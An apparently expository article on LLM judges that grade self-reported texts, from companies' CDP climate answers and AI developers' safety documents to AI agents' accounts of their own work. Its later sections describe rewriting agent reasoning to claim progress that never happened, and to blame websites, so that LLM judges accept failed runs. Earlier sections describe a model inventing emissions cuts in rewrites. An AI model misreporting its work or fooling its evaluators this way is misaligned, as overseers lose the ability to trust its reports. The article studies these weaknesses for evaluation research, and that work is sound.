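
### A rating and a contest

The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Its instructions were to consider accuracy, specificity, completeness and clarity as well as content, to ignore length and irrelevant information, and to be wary of greenwashing.

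In the first scoring method, the judge model gives each rating from 1 to 5 a probability, and the answer's score is the average of the ratings weighted by those probabilities. If the model gives a 3 a probability of 70% and a 4 a probability of 30%, the answer scores 3.3. These scores separated the A-List companies from the others better when the instructions included an example of an answer that deserved a 5.

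The second method is pairwise comparison. The judge compares each answer with 24 randomly chosen answers from other companies, picking the better one each time. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the answer wins, so 18 wins out of 24 would give 75, although the researchers again used probabilities instead of simple wins. Because this method takes 24 times as many judgements, they ran it on the 147 A-List companies and only 147 of the others.

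Both methods gave A-List companies higher scores on average. At the best cut-off, the share of A-List companies scoring above it was about 44 percentage points larger than the share of other companies. For example, 70% of A-List companies and 26% of the rest might score above the cut-off. Across the whole sample, that would be 103 A-List companies and 330 others, so A-List companies would make up 24% of those above the cut-off, compared with 10% of all companies.

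That is useful information from two questions, but the two groups are far from cleanly separated. By Chuang and colleagues' own figures, the groups' score distributions overlapped by about 56% on the rating and 53% in pairwise comparison, though they call the overlap "relatively small".

### Rewriting 100 answers

Chuang and colleagues then picked 100 companies that were not on the A-List and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite their answers. They told the model that the company wanted to be on the A-List, and asked for more specificity, clarity, completeness and depth, and for terms that would make the company seem "more environmentally driven". Specificity, clarity and completeness were also among the judge's criteria, so the rewriter, like Contestant in the strategic classification game, had a good idea of Jury's criteria.

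The model rewrote each answer under three versions of the prompt. The first had no constraints. The second added an accuracy rule against turning planned actions into completed ones or targets into results. The third also required the model to keep the original word count. The accuracy rule is narrow because it does not forbid new plans or details.

One company had written, in poor English, that it aimed to lower its emissions by using 25% less refrigeration gas. The strictest rewrite only tidied the language. When the rewrite had to stay accurate but its length could change, the model added that the company was "implementing advanced energy-efficient technologies", which the original never mentioned. With no constraints, the model also made up a claim that the company had already achieved a 10% reduction.

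The table shows the average scores for the 100 answers, with the rise over the original in brackets.

| Version of the answers | Rating, 1 to 5 | Pairwise score, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 48.2 |
| Accuracy and length fixed | 3.20 (+0.24) | 50.8 (+2.6) |
| Accuracy fixed | 3.52 (+0.56) | 58.7 (+10.5) |
| No constraints | 3.59 (+0.63) | 61.8 (+13.6) |

Most of the increase came when the model was allowed to write more. Dropping the accuracy rule as well added only 0.07 points to the rating and 3.1 to the pairwise score. The longer rewrites typically contained phrases such as "environmental stewardship" and vague plans for meeting the company's stated targets. Many of these additions would worsen a company's result on the cheap talk index, but this judge seems to have scored them favorably.

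Part of the smallest increase may be harmless. Corrections to grammar and spelling were especially common for companies outside English-speaking countries. If the judge had marked down a sound target for poor English, clearer wording could bring the score closer to what the company deserved. But some of the strictest rewrites replaced useful information with platitudes or buried clear descriptions in jargon. The paper doesn't report separate scores for those answers, which would have been a good test of whether the judge gave lower scores when information was lost or obscured.

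### Small rises and a shrinking gap

Whether an increase of 0.24 on a scale from 1 to 5 is minor depends on how far apart the two groups were to begin with.

Chuang and colleagues measured this with the earth mover distance, which is the average distance that one group's scores would have to move along the scale to match the other group's distribution. They divided it by the length of the scale, so 0 means the two groups have identical distributions and 1 means their scores are at opposite ends.

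Suppose three ordinary companies score 2, 3 and 3, and three A-List companies score 3, 3 and 4. Matching the two sets in order means moving the scores by 1, 0 and 1 points, an average of 0.67. Dividing by 4, the length of the 1-to-5 scale, gives a distance of about 0.17. If a rewrite raises the lowest score from 2 to 3, the ordinary companies' average rises by only a third of a point, but the distance halves to about 0.08.

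The real gap on the rating also started at 0.17. The next table shows how the gap between the 100 companies and the A-List changed. The figures in brackets are the share of the original gap that disappeared.

| Version of the answers | Gap on the rating | Gap in pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy and length fixed | 0.11 (35%) | 0.18 (25%) |
| Accuracy fixed | 0.03 (82%) | 0.11 (54%) |
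| No constraints | 0.02 (88%) | 0.08 (67%) |

The longer "accurate" rewrites removed most of the difference in rating between ordinary companies and CDP's leaders, so these ratings would have been little help to an investor trying to find the leaders.

The first drop in the pairwise column may be too large. If all scores rose equally, an increase of 2.6 points out of 100 should narrow the gap by about 0.03, but the reported gap narrowed by 0.06. All the rating figures and the later pairwise figures fit the changes in average scores much better. The original pairwise gap may therefore have been closer to 0.21, and the strictest rewrites would then have closed about an eighth of it. A change in the shape of the score distribution could also explain the mismatch.

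Chuang and colleagues consider pairwise comparison more robust than rating because it starts with a larger gap. It also lost a smaller share of that gap under every constraint, which is better evidence of robustness. The larger starting gap is only partly convincing because pairwise scores naturally spread across the whole scale, while ratings cluster around 3 and 4. Stretching a set of scores increases the earth mover distance without changing how the companies rank.

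The A-List answers in this comparison had not been rewritten. If they had been, some of the gap would probably have returned, but not all of it. Weak answers gained the most, and most rewritten answers were rated no higher than about 4, so strong answers had less room to improve. Pairwise scores also would not show any general inflation if every company rewrote its answer, because each win is another company's loss and the average would stay around 50.

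### How robust the judge is

The paper concludes that the judge is "quite robust" as long as the rewrites are roughly truthful. Its best evidence is that few answers made large jumps. Even when the rewrites were unconstrained, only 7% of answers gained 1.5 points or more on the rating, or 40 points or more in pairwise comparison. No answer went from 1 to 4, or from 30 to 80. An investor who only wants to exclude companies with very poor answers could still get some use from the scores. Finding the best companies is harder, because many ordinary answers scored close to the A-List ones even before rewriting.

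The researchers also argue that a judge with only the text cannot be expected to recognise an invented fact. This is reasonable, but it makes their results hard to interpret, because invented facts got into the rewrites that were supposed to be accurate. The paper states that false information appeared only in the unconstrained rewrites, but then reports that several of the "fixed accuracy" rewrites contained many fabricated claims, including percentage cuts in emissions. An unknown share of the 0.56 increase therefore came from invented facts rather than better wording. People could have separated the two effects by reading the 100 rewrites and marking every new claim.

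The strictest rewrites seemed to contain the fewest invented claims, so Chuang and colleagues use them as a rough measure of the effect of wording alone. The judge does fairly well by that measure. But the length limit also kept the model from adding vague but truthful padding that a real company could add, so the effect of wording in practice could be well above 0.24 points.

To test whether the judge rewarded length, the researchers doubled the original answers by repeating each one in full. Most scores fell, and they concluded that length was not the explanation. The test rules out a judge that simply counts words, but not one that rewards fluent padding, because word-for-word repetition is easy to spot. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that rewritten answers gained an average of 0.125 rating points for every 10% of extra length, and suggest that the judge may associate length with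 quality even when the extra text is "fluff".

These results come from one small model acting as both judge and rewriter, so some of the increase may reflect LLM judges' tendency to favour their own output. Grading the same texts with a different model could show how much. Current models are far stronger, but it is unclear whether that would help the judge detect padding more than it would help the rewriter disguise it.

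The rewriter also had only one attempt at each answer and never saw a score. A determined company could generate twenty versions, grade them with a similar judge and submit the highest-scoring one. The experiment therefore probably understates how much rewriting could raise a score, at least with a judge like this one.

Real companies have a reason to be more careful than the unconstrained rewriter. Chuang and colleagues point out that company officers have to approve the answers. An officer who knows that no 10% reduction took place should delete that claim, but might well leave in a sentence about "optimizing our operational processes", which is too vague to be clearly false.

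### What an A grade depends on

The A-List is a label based more on what companies write than on the outcomes they achieve. According to CDP's *Scoring Introduction 2023* (2023), neither CDP nor the organisations that score for it verify the information in individual responses. At the management level, the third of four levels, scores depend more on whether a company discloses its processes than on whether its actions work. Some questions award points for company-specific details or a case study. CDP's scorers and GPT-4o-mini could therefore agree about a company because they read the same claims and valued the same kind of detail.

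Companies do need some outside evidence to make the A List. Under the 2023 rules, a company needed independent verification of all its Scope 1 and 2 emissions and at least 70% of its emissions in one Scope 3 category. CDP also checked candidates for bad publicity using RepRisk, the database of negative news that Bingler and colleagues used for their controversy score. The study's data are from 2022, and CDP tightened its A-List checks in 2023, so the earlier rules may have been weaker. Verification also shows only that an emissions figure is right, and a company's verified emissions can still be high or rising.

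CDP explains in its 2026 guidance that a score reflects the quality and maturity of a company's disclosure, not its absolute environmental performance. Only 6% of assessed companies achieved the top score this year, according to Sustainability Online's *Small group of businesses taking the lead on environmental stewardship, says CDP* (2026).

The experiment therefore measured how much rewriting obscures the difference between two groups that CDP had separated mainly by reading their answers. It did not test whether the judge could tell companies with falling emissions from companies with rising ones, or whether rewriting would get a company onto the A-List. CDP's scorers follow detailed criteria for each question, many of which require specific data, so tone may influence them less than it influences a model asked for an overall rating.

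AI-written answers to this questionnaire are now common enough that CDP helps produce them. In July 2026, it introduced an optional tool that searches a company's existing reports and suggests answers (CDP, 2026). Almost 800 customers had early access. CDP reports that in early tests the tool cut preparation time by an average of 40% and improved the "depth and coverage" of answers by 60%.

Unlike the rewriter in the experiment, this tool looks for additional information, so a longer answer may contain more facts. It could also reduce the disadvantage of companies with small sustainability teams or weak English. But the reports it draws on are also self-reported, and the experiment's rewriter was asked for greater depth too, among other things. Comparing the tool's suggestions with the source documents would show how much of the extra depth is information.

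### Human readers and AI-written disclosures

People may be nearly as susceptible to this kind of writing. In *The Impact of Generative AI on the Perpetuation and Detection of Greenwashing*, published in *Business Strategy and the Environment*, participants considered AI-generated sustainability disclosures more positive and more credible than real ones.

*Greenwashed AI reports were judged as credible* (White, 2026) describes the experiment, which Ruth Dimes and Charl de Villiers ran as part of a postgraduate course at the University of Auckland. Students used ChatGPT to write a chief executive's statement to shareholders for a fictional forestry company in New Zealand. Dimes mixed these statements with three real corporate reports, and other students rated them without knowing which were which. The raters found the ChatGPT statements more credible and were more willing to invest in the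 companies behind them.

These raters had studied sustainability reporting and greenwashing, so they were better prepared than most people. But they had no money at stake, and a professional investor might have looked harder for problems. The comparison group of three real reports was also small and possibly unrepresentative.

A bigger problem is that the AI-written and real texts differed in more than wording. De Villiers explained to White that the real companies had to admit to certain problems, while the fictional one had none. Readers may have preferred the ChatGPT statements because they described a better company. Chuang and colleagues' experiment is stronger here because each rewrite started from a real company's own answer. Giving Auckland's raters two versions of the same real report would have tested their response to wording more directly.

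Dimes and de Villiers also ran the ChatGPT statements through a greenwashing detection tool, which gave them high scores. The students reacted to the same statements in the opposite way. This doesn't show that the tool was right, because the company was fictional and had no conduct to check the claims against.

The students who wrote the statements were supposed to keep prompting ChatGPT to improve them, but they mostly accepted its first attempt. The statements that students edited were no less "greenwashy" than the unedited ones. White takes this as a sign that human intervention can do little to reduce greenwashing. But the students had no real company records to check the text against, and no one's reputation depended on the result. A sustainability manager with the meter readings and a legal duty to report them accurately might edit differently.

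If the raters' preference does extend to real disclosures, annotators could pass it on to evaluators trained on their labels.

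## Grading AI developers on their own documentation

Researchers have built evaluators to grade the documents that AI developers publish about the safety of their own systems. Outsiders can often check the claims in these documents directly. Anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it for something its documentation says it will refuse, whereas reading a cement maker's annual report won't show what happened in its kilns. Even so, most studies grade only the documents.

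### Model cards, safety frameworks and the laws behind them

Researchers at Google proposed the model card in 2019 to document a single AI model, including its intended uses and limitations. A system card covers the whole product, including the safeguards around the model. In a frontier safety framework, a developer of highly capable models says which dangerous abilities it will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if a model has them.

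The fourth kind of document is the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit or filter job applications. Providers write it to show how their systems meet the Act's requirements. Assessors use it, but the public rarely sees it.

California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. It can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). New York will require published frameworks from January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

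### Lawyers and language models grade the same excerpts

Companies rarely publish their EU AI Act documentation, so *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write some. The model generated fictional AI systems for eight high-risk uses, including credit scoring and emergency dispatch. It then wrote short profiles of how each system might violate or comply with one of five articles of the Act, and turned each profile into an excerpt of technical documentation. The researchers steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards violations.

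Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers served as annotators, and three of them rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Their agreement was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651, though this was far above the 0.17 for climate specificity. On one credit-scoring excerpt, for example, the three scores were 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict annotator and one unusually lenient one, and excluding both raises alpha to 0.786.

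Ten LLMs then did the same task, and Marino and colleagues compared each model's score with the experts' median. Their main measure was a weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ,

where Oᵢⱼ is the share of excerpts that the experts scored i and the model scored j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share that chance alone would produce. Squaring the difference means that a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error. The table shows five of the ten models.

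| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Above the experts' median | Below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts' median score on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. This doesn't mean it is more reliable than a lawyer, because a median of three scores is less noisy than one person's score. A fairer test is whether a model agrees with two of the annotators at least as well as the third does. Gemini passed this test for all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none. These models are at least a year old, so current ones may do better.

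The weaker models mostly erred by being too lenient, which is the more worrying error if a regulator uses them to decide which systems need a closer look. But GPT-4o ranked the excerpts almost as well as Gemini did, so someone who knew that it scored about half a point too high could raise the pass mark to compensate.

Marino and colleagues instead tried to fix the leniency by changing the prompt, replacing an instruction to be "rigorous but fair" with one to be critical and "harsh but fair". They also tested GPT-4o without the text of the law.

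| GPT-4o's instructions | Average bias | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous but fair | +0.458 | 0.775 | 0.842 | 0.558 |
| Harsh but fair | +0.125 | 0.722 | 0.791 | 0.642 |
| No text of the law | +0.583 | 0.654 | 0.752 | 0.717 |

The harsh prompt removed most of the bias but worsened everything else. Lowering every score by the same amount would barely have changed the ranking, so the drop in rank correlation means that the prompt also lowered some scores that the experts thought were deserved. The decline when the law's text was left out is more encouraging, since it suggests that GPT-4o was using the legal requirements and not just reacting to a professional tone.

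LLMs have done worse on a related task. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) compared an LLM's scores for AI safety documents with those of three people, who largely agreed with one another. The model's scores differed from theirs by 1 to 2 points on average on a 5-point scale, and the paper recommends using the model only to draft material for human review.

### A fictional system has no hidden facts

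The systems in AIReg-Bench exist only in their descriptions, so no excerpt can be false in the sense of contradicting the system it describes. An expert who suspected a lie could not check by inspecting training data or questioning an engineer.

Marino and colleagues also excluded dishonesty by prompting GPT-4.1-mini not to produce violations that were errors in the documentation, such as "lies or missing details". This makes sense for a test of legal reading, but it means that the invented companies' documents disclose their violations.

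In the paper's worked example, a company sells software that predicts road hazards. The company admits in its documentation that less than 12% of its incident reports come from outlying neighbourhoods, which contain about 35% of the road network, and that the software gave incidents in under-sampled areas risk scores that were 17% lower on average. The experts gave the excerpt 2, 3 and 3, and Gemini gave it 3, all citing these gaps.

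A less candid company could leave out the comparison and write that its data cover 25 urban districts, which is also true in the example, and might well get a higher score for the same software. An evaluator could even do well on this benchmark partly by looking for admissions. On real documents, that would penalise honest companies, as AIMSCheck's status labels could. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could "game" LLM graders by manipulating their documentation, but their experiment doesn't measure how easy this would be. One model wrote all the excerpts under the same instructions to be sober and concrete, so their wording probably varies less than real companies' wording does.

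For a better test, a model could write two excerpts from the same hidden profile, one candid and one evasive, and researchers could measure how much higher the evasive one scores.

### What completeness scores measure

Other evaluators check whether developers have disclosed enough, without judging compliance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes one that searches the web for a model's documentation and scores it on topics such as training data, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) and child safety. Three LLMs each label a topic's coverage as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. Safety evaluations make up 25% of the total score and critical risks, such as cyberattacks, another 20%.

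The researchers scored 50 models for less than $3. Developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most others scored below 60%. The biggest gap was in information about deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 available points. A cheap tool that finds such gaps is useful because a regulator or customer can then ask the developer what it knows.

The paper doesn't report a comparison with human raters, so it is unclear how often the three LLMs are right. Majority voting removes some random errors, but not mistakes that all three models make.

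A more basic limitation is that the score doesn't depend on whether the disclosed results are good or bad. A developer whose model resisted 99% of jailbreak attempts and one whose model resisted 10% should both get full marks for the topic if they report the result with full details of the test. The researchers argue that the system is hard to game because it requires specific methods and results, much as the AIMS.au rules exclude vague claims about modern slavery. That requirement excludes empty statements, but three LLMs reading the same fabricated result have no more evidence than one. An LLM judge can have the same problem when it evaluates an AI agent, because it may have no evidence beyond the agent's account of its own work.

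Completeness also depends on how much effort a developer puts into disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly assessment of how much major AI companies disclose, reports considerably higher scores for companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the assessors. AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. The increase helps people who want information about its models, but it doesn't show that the models became safer.

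### Safety keywords follow the developer

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. Nearly all had a model card, and 75% had some safety-specific information. But the safety sections often relied on general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how it was tested, what went wrong or when its safeguards failed. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) similarly found that almost all recommended model cards discussed bias and performance limits but lacked comprehensive risk assessments.

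Chae and colleagues then counted keywords related to safety, such as terms for information security and for chemical or biological weapons. The counts depended much more on who had made the model than on how popular it was, and downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of these keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. When the researchers mapped the cards by the similarity of their text, cards from the same developer tended to cluster.

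This makes shortcut learning possible. An evaluator trained on these cards to identify well-tested models could instead learn to recognise each developer's house style, as the pneumonia classifier learned to recognise hospitals. It would then give a poorly tested model a good score if the developer's template looked thorough. The shortcut might still work reasonably well if developers with detailed cards also test more carefully, but a keyword count can't show whether they do. The 500 cards also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because developers probably reuse text across related models.

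Software can now write the cards too. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) presents one tool that rearranges existing cards to fit a standard template and another that writes new cards from a model's files and any associated research paper. The researchers tested both on 48 models. The new cards were very similar in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity score of about 0.9. About 54% of the new cards were entirely correct, and the typical flawed card had one inaccurate section.

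This comparison used the developers' own cards as the standard, so the tool could repeat a developer's false claim and still score well. The test was also fairly easy, because Toma and colleagues chose popular models with long English cards and the tool relied heavily on the associated papers, which models without cards may also lack.

Generated cards could help users find information that developers have scattered across files. They would also raise completeness scores without anyone running another safety test. The rearranging tool is instructed to write "Not available" when the original contains nothing for a section. This is a good safeguard because readers learn more from a visible gap than from a fluent paragraph that hides it.

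### Twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues took a slower approach, reading the frameworks of twelve developers and scoring each on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a reason and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores, so a developer or critic can dispute any of them.

The median score was only 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that much of the shortfall comes from developers not adopting what others have already written down. For example, seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving internal auditors.

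Wording affects these scores by design. A developer that "may consider" pausing development gets less credit than one that commits to pausing. Rewarding this difference is more defensible than rewarding a confident tone in a sustainability report, because changing "may" to "will" changes what the developer has promised, and the text of a framework is the right evidence for what a developer has committed to do. Under a law that punishes developers for violating their own frameworks, breaking a firm promise also has legal consequences, which makes the promise more credible.

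A developer's documentation is poor evidence of whether it does what the documentation describes. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method could underrate a company with good but unpublished practices and overrate one that breaks detailed promises. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Their criteria also give more weight to whether a process exists than to how good it is, so a developer could get credit for defining a danger threshold that is far too high.

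The choice of documents also matters. xAI scored about 80% in AI Transparency Atlas, among the highest results, but only 16% here. The two scores are compatible because the first measures how much public documentation covers and the second measures what a framework commits its author to. But a customer who treated them as safety scores could reach very different conclusions about xAI depending on which one they used. Stelling and colleagues also ranked Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while two broader assessments ranked it lower.

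Another possible concern is that SaferAI, which conducted the assessment, had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third with 24%. SaferAI disclosed its involvement, and its advice may have improved G42's actual commitments. Still, a developer that gets help from its grader has an advantage over one that has to guess what the grader wants.

### Changes that developers did not announce

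A good score can also become outdated when a developer revises its framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and checked whether each developer's announcement or changelog described the changes. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences.

The study calculates two rates,

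strict rate = (S + P) / M and lenient rate = S / M,

where M is the number of material changes, S is the number that the developer's account doesn't identify at all, and P is the number that it only partly identifies. In the eight revisions for which developers published an account, M was 392, S was 118 and P was 134. The strict rate was therefore 64% and the lenient rate 30%. In the large middle group, a changelog might mention that procedures had changed and leave the reader to find out how.

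Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. By the strict measure, developers did not announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. In one case, Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling of 2020–2024 rates from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, and described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

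These figures depend on difficult judgements, and Zhu was the only human coder. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks. On a sample of 50 items, two other Claude models agreed moderately with the final codes about whether a change had been announced, with alphas of about 0.6. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes, so the broad result doesn't depend on which of these coders is right. But Anthropic, which makes Claude, also wrote the frameworks that account for 165 of the 392 changes. Human coders or another company's model would be a more independent check.

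A weaker text doesn't necessarily mean weaker safety practices. A developer might drop a commitment because a better method has replaced it, or because lawyers worry about a promise that the company intends to keep anyway. Zhu doesn't infer that developers meant to conceal anything.

Automated evaluators are well suited to comparing versions of a developer's promises. They can check both versions directly, so they don't need to trust the developer's account of its own conduct. An evaluator that reads only the latest version would miss the change.

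California requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their framework, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed. Zhu argues that developers should also have to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic has published marked-up versions for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

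### Testing systems against their documents

Comparing documentation scores with independent tests of the same systems would be the most direct way to find out whether the scores reflect substance. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest study is *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), in which Moshood, Bolante and colleagues tested individual claims but did not score the documents. They found 56 safety claims in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and judged 29 of them testable by prompting the models. Most of the rest concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider could not repeat. A public set of harmful requests covered only 17 of the 29. For 9 of those, the right test was whether the model refused.

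The researchers turned 97 harmful requests into 1,836 variations, for example by replacing words or changing who was asking. Both models had refused more than 95% of the original requests. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original but seemed to comply with a variation. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of these. In the others, the variation had changed the request's intent, the model hadn't complied, or the reviewers couldn't confirm both that the intent was unchanged and that the model had complied.

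The 19 confirmed cases contradicted 6 of the 9 claims, but they made up about 0.5% of the 3,672 responses. A single failure disproves a claim that a model always refuses, but all 19 would not disprove a claim that it usually refuses, so counting contradicted claims can make a developer with precise claims look worse than one with vague claims. Some matches between claims and tests are also debatable. For example, one claim came from a discussion of a question-answering test for bias, but the researchers judged it contradicted based on a request for offensive terms.

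Outsiders can also check the test scores in developers' documentation, but they rarely do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Among 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 52% differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Different settings can produce different results, and some groups may not include the developer at all, so these differences don't show that developers inflate their scores. Developers rarely provide enough detail to identify the cause. For 180 combinations that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders' entries contained 17% of them.

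*The novelty exposed* (2026) found a similar shortage of outside evidence in 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only 8 included any third-party evaluation.

A proper comparison would need more than the twelve developers with published frameworks. With twelve, the correlation between documentation scores and test results would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Hugging Face offers a much larger sample, because anyone can download the models and test them. Researchers could score several hundred model cards, run the same safety tests on every model, and see whether the scores predict the results among models from the same developer, so that differences in house style between developers couldn't explain the whole correlation.

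Outsiders need more help from developers to assess the most capable commercial systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for third-party assessment partly because independent evaluators have no commercial ties to the developer, but notes that they need access to the models and permission to test them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), current assessments vary widely in scope and access, public reporting is sparse, and companies often update their systems without letting outsiders reassess the risks. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could supply some of the missing evidence if auditors examine what developers do as well as what they write, and if researchers can see the results.

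## Judges that read an AI agent's own account of its work

AI agents also write self-reported documents. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Before each step, it usually writes some reasoning about what it sees and what it will do next. At the end, it often tells the user what it did. Both the reasoning and the final message can be wrong. For example, an agent may click on 31 March and then write that it has selected a hotel room from 30 March.

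LLM judges that grade agents often read the agents' own accounts of their work. They have an advantage over readers of sustainability reports because they usually also see some direct evidence of what happened, such as screenshots or the finished code. If the two conflict, a judge should go by the evidence.

### Why judges see the agent's reasoning

A program can check some tasks by running software tests or inspecting a database. Tasks such as finding a suitable package holiday are harder for a program to check. For these, developers give an LLM judge the agent's trajectory, the step-by-step record of what the agent saw, wrote and did. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), for example, judges of web agents received the goal, each step's web address, action and reasoning, and a text version of the final page.

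An agent's reasoning helps judges make sense of its actions. A log may record only a click on button 147, while the reasoning shows that this button starts a search. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that removing the reasoning lowered many judges' recall, the share of successful runs they accept. For OpenAI's o4-mini, recall fell by about 13 points.

An agent's account of its own work can hide a failure. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that explains its plan and ends with a polished confirmation even though the booking failed. The paper argues that accepting a failure, which can put a broken agent into use, is worse than rejecting a success, which only leads to a retry or a discarded sample.

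Some evidence suggests that evaluators rely too heavily on the agent's account. *R2E-Gym* (2025) examined models trained to judge coding agents without running the code. These models relied heavily on the agent's written thoughts, even though the final code change determines whether the agent succeeded. In one example, a model accepted an incorrect change while its attention, a measure of which parts of the input it weighted most, was concentrated on the agent's thoughts. Attention is only a rough guide to what causes a verdict, so a better test is to change the thoughts and see whether the verdict changes.

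### Changing the reasoning and nothing else

*Gaming the Judge* used 800 agent runs from 659 web tasks, such as shopping and booking travel. The paper's scores imply that 360 of the runs had failed. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the agent's reasoning at every step, while the actions and screenshots stayed the same. Nine models that can read images then judged the runs. A judge that graded only the agent's conduct would have given both versions the same verdict.

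Two kinds of rewrite changed only the style, making the agent sound more confident or more careful. Three others changed the content by claiming progress that never happened, blaming the website for problems that never occurred, or reinterpreting the task so that the agent's actions seemed to fit it.

Confident wording raised false positive rates by 5 to 10 points, and careful wording had a smaller effect. Invented progress raised them by 20 to 30 points for two judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. The table shows the effect of invented progress on four judges, with and without a warning not to trust the agent's thoughts.

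| Judge | F1 on original runs | False positive rate on original runs | Rise from invented progress | Rise with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 86.5% | 6.4% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.5% | 15.6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 29.2% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 80.6% | 41.9% | 36 points | 32 points |

For GPT-4o, this means accepting about 203 of the 360 failed runs instead of 105. If it still accepted the same successful runs, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded would fall from 79% to about 67%.

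The wrong hotel date comes from one of these runs, in which the agent had to find a package in Beppu, Japan, from 30 March to 2 April but clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the error and judged the run a failure. In the rewritten version, the agent claimed that it had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed the date. Gemini then judged the run a success, although the log still showed the click on 31 March.

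In another run, an agent looked for cruises through the Suez Canal, found none and stopped. The rewrite described its clicks on irrelevant pages as a "systematic and exhaustive review", and Gemini accepted the absence of cruises as a valid result. This case is less clear-cut, because "no such cruises on this website" could be a reasonable answer after a proper search. But the rewrite did not make the agent's search any more thorough.

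A judge's F1 score on the original runs did not predict how well it would resist the rewrites. GLM-4.1V and Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost the same, at 85.7% and 85.5%, but invented progress affected GLM far more. A lenient judge can still have a high F1 score, because accepting more runs raises recall even as it lets in more failures. Among the judges in the table, the false positive rate on the original runs was a better predictor. The two judges that accepted the most failed runs there were also the easiest to mislead.

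Difficulty reading screenshots may explain part of the effect. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written descriptions, invented progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points instead of 27.3. The effect was still large, even though the judge had the evidence in plain text.

The labels are a weak point in the study. Experts had labelled 300 of the runs, but GPT-5 labelled the other 500. The researchers trusted GPT-5 because it agreed perfectly with one person on 50 test runs, but the scores they report for other models imply that only two or four of those 50 had succeeded. The test therefore gives little evidence of how often GPT-5 mistakes a success for a failure. Labelling errors matter less for the comparison between original and rewritten runs, because both versions of a run have the same label.

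The researchers also ran a small experiment without rewriting anything afterwards. They gave the same 50 tasks to two agents based on GPT-5 mini. They told one agent to report problems faithfully and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. The agents' true success rates were nearly identical, but GLM-4.1V overstated the confident agent's success by 19.6 points and GPT-4o by 22.9. Instructions like these can also change what an agent does, so the rewrites isolate the effect of the text better. But the result suggests that an ordinary instruction about tone can make an agent look much better than it is.

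### Stricter judges reject good work too

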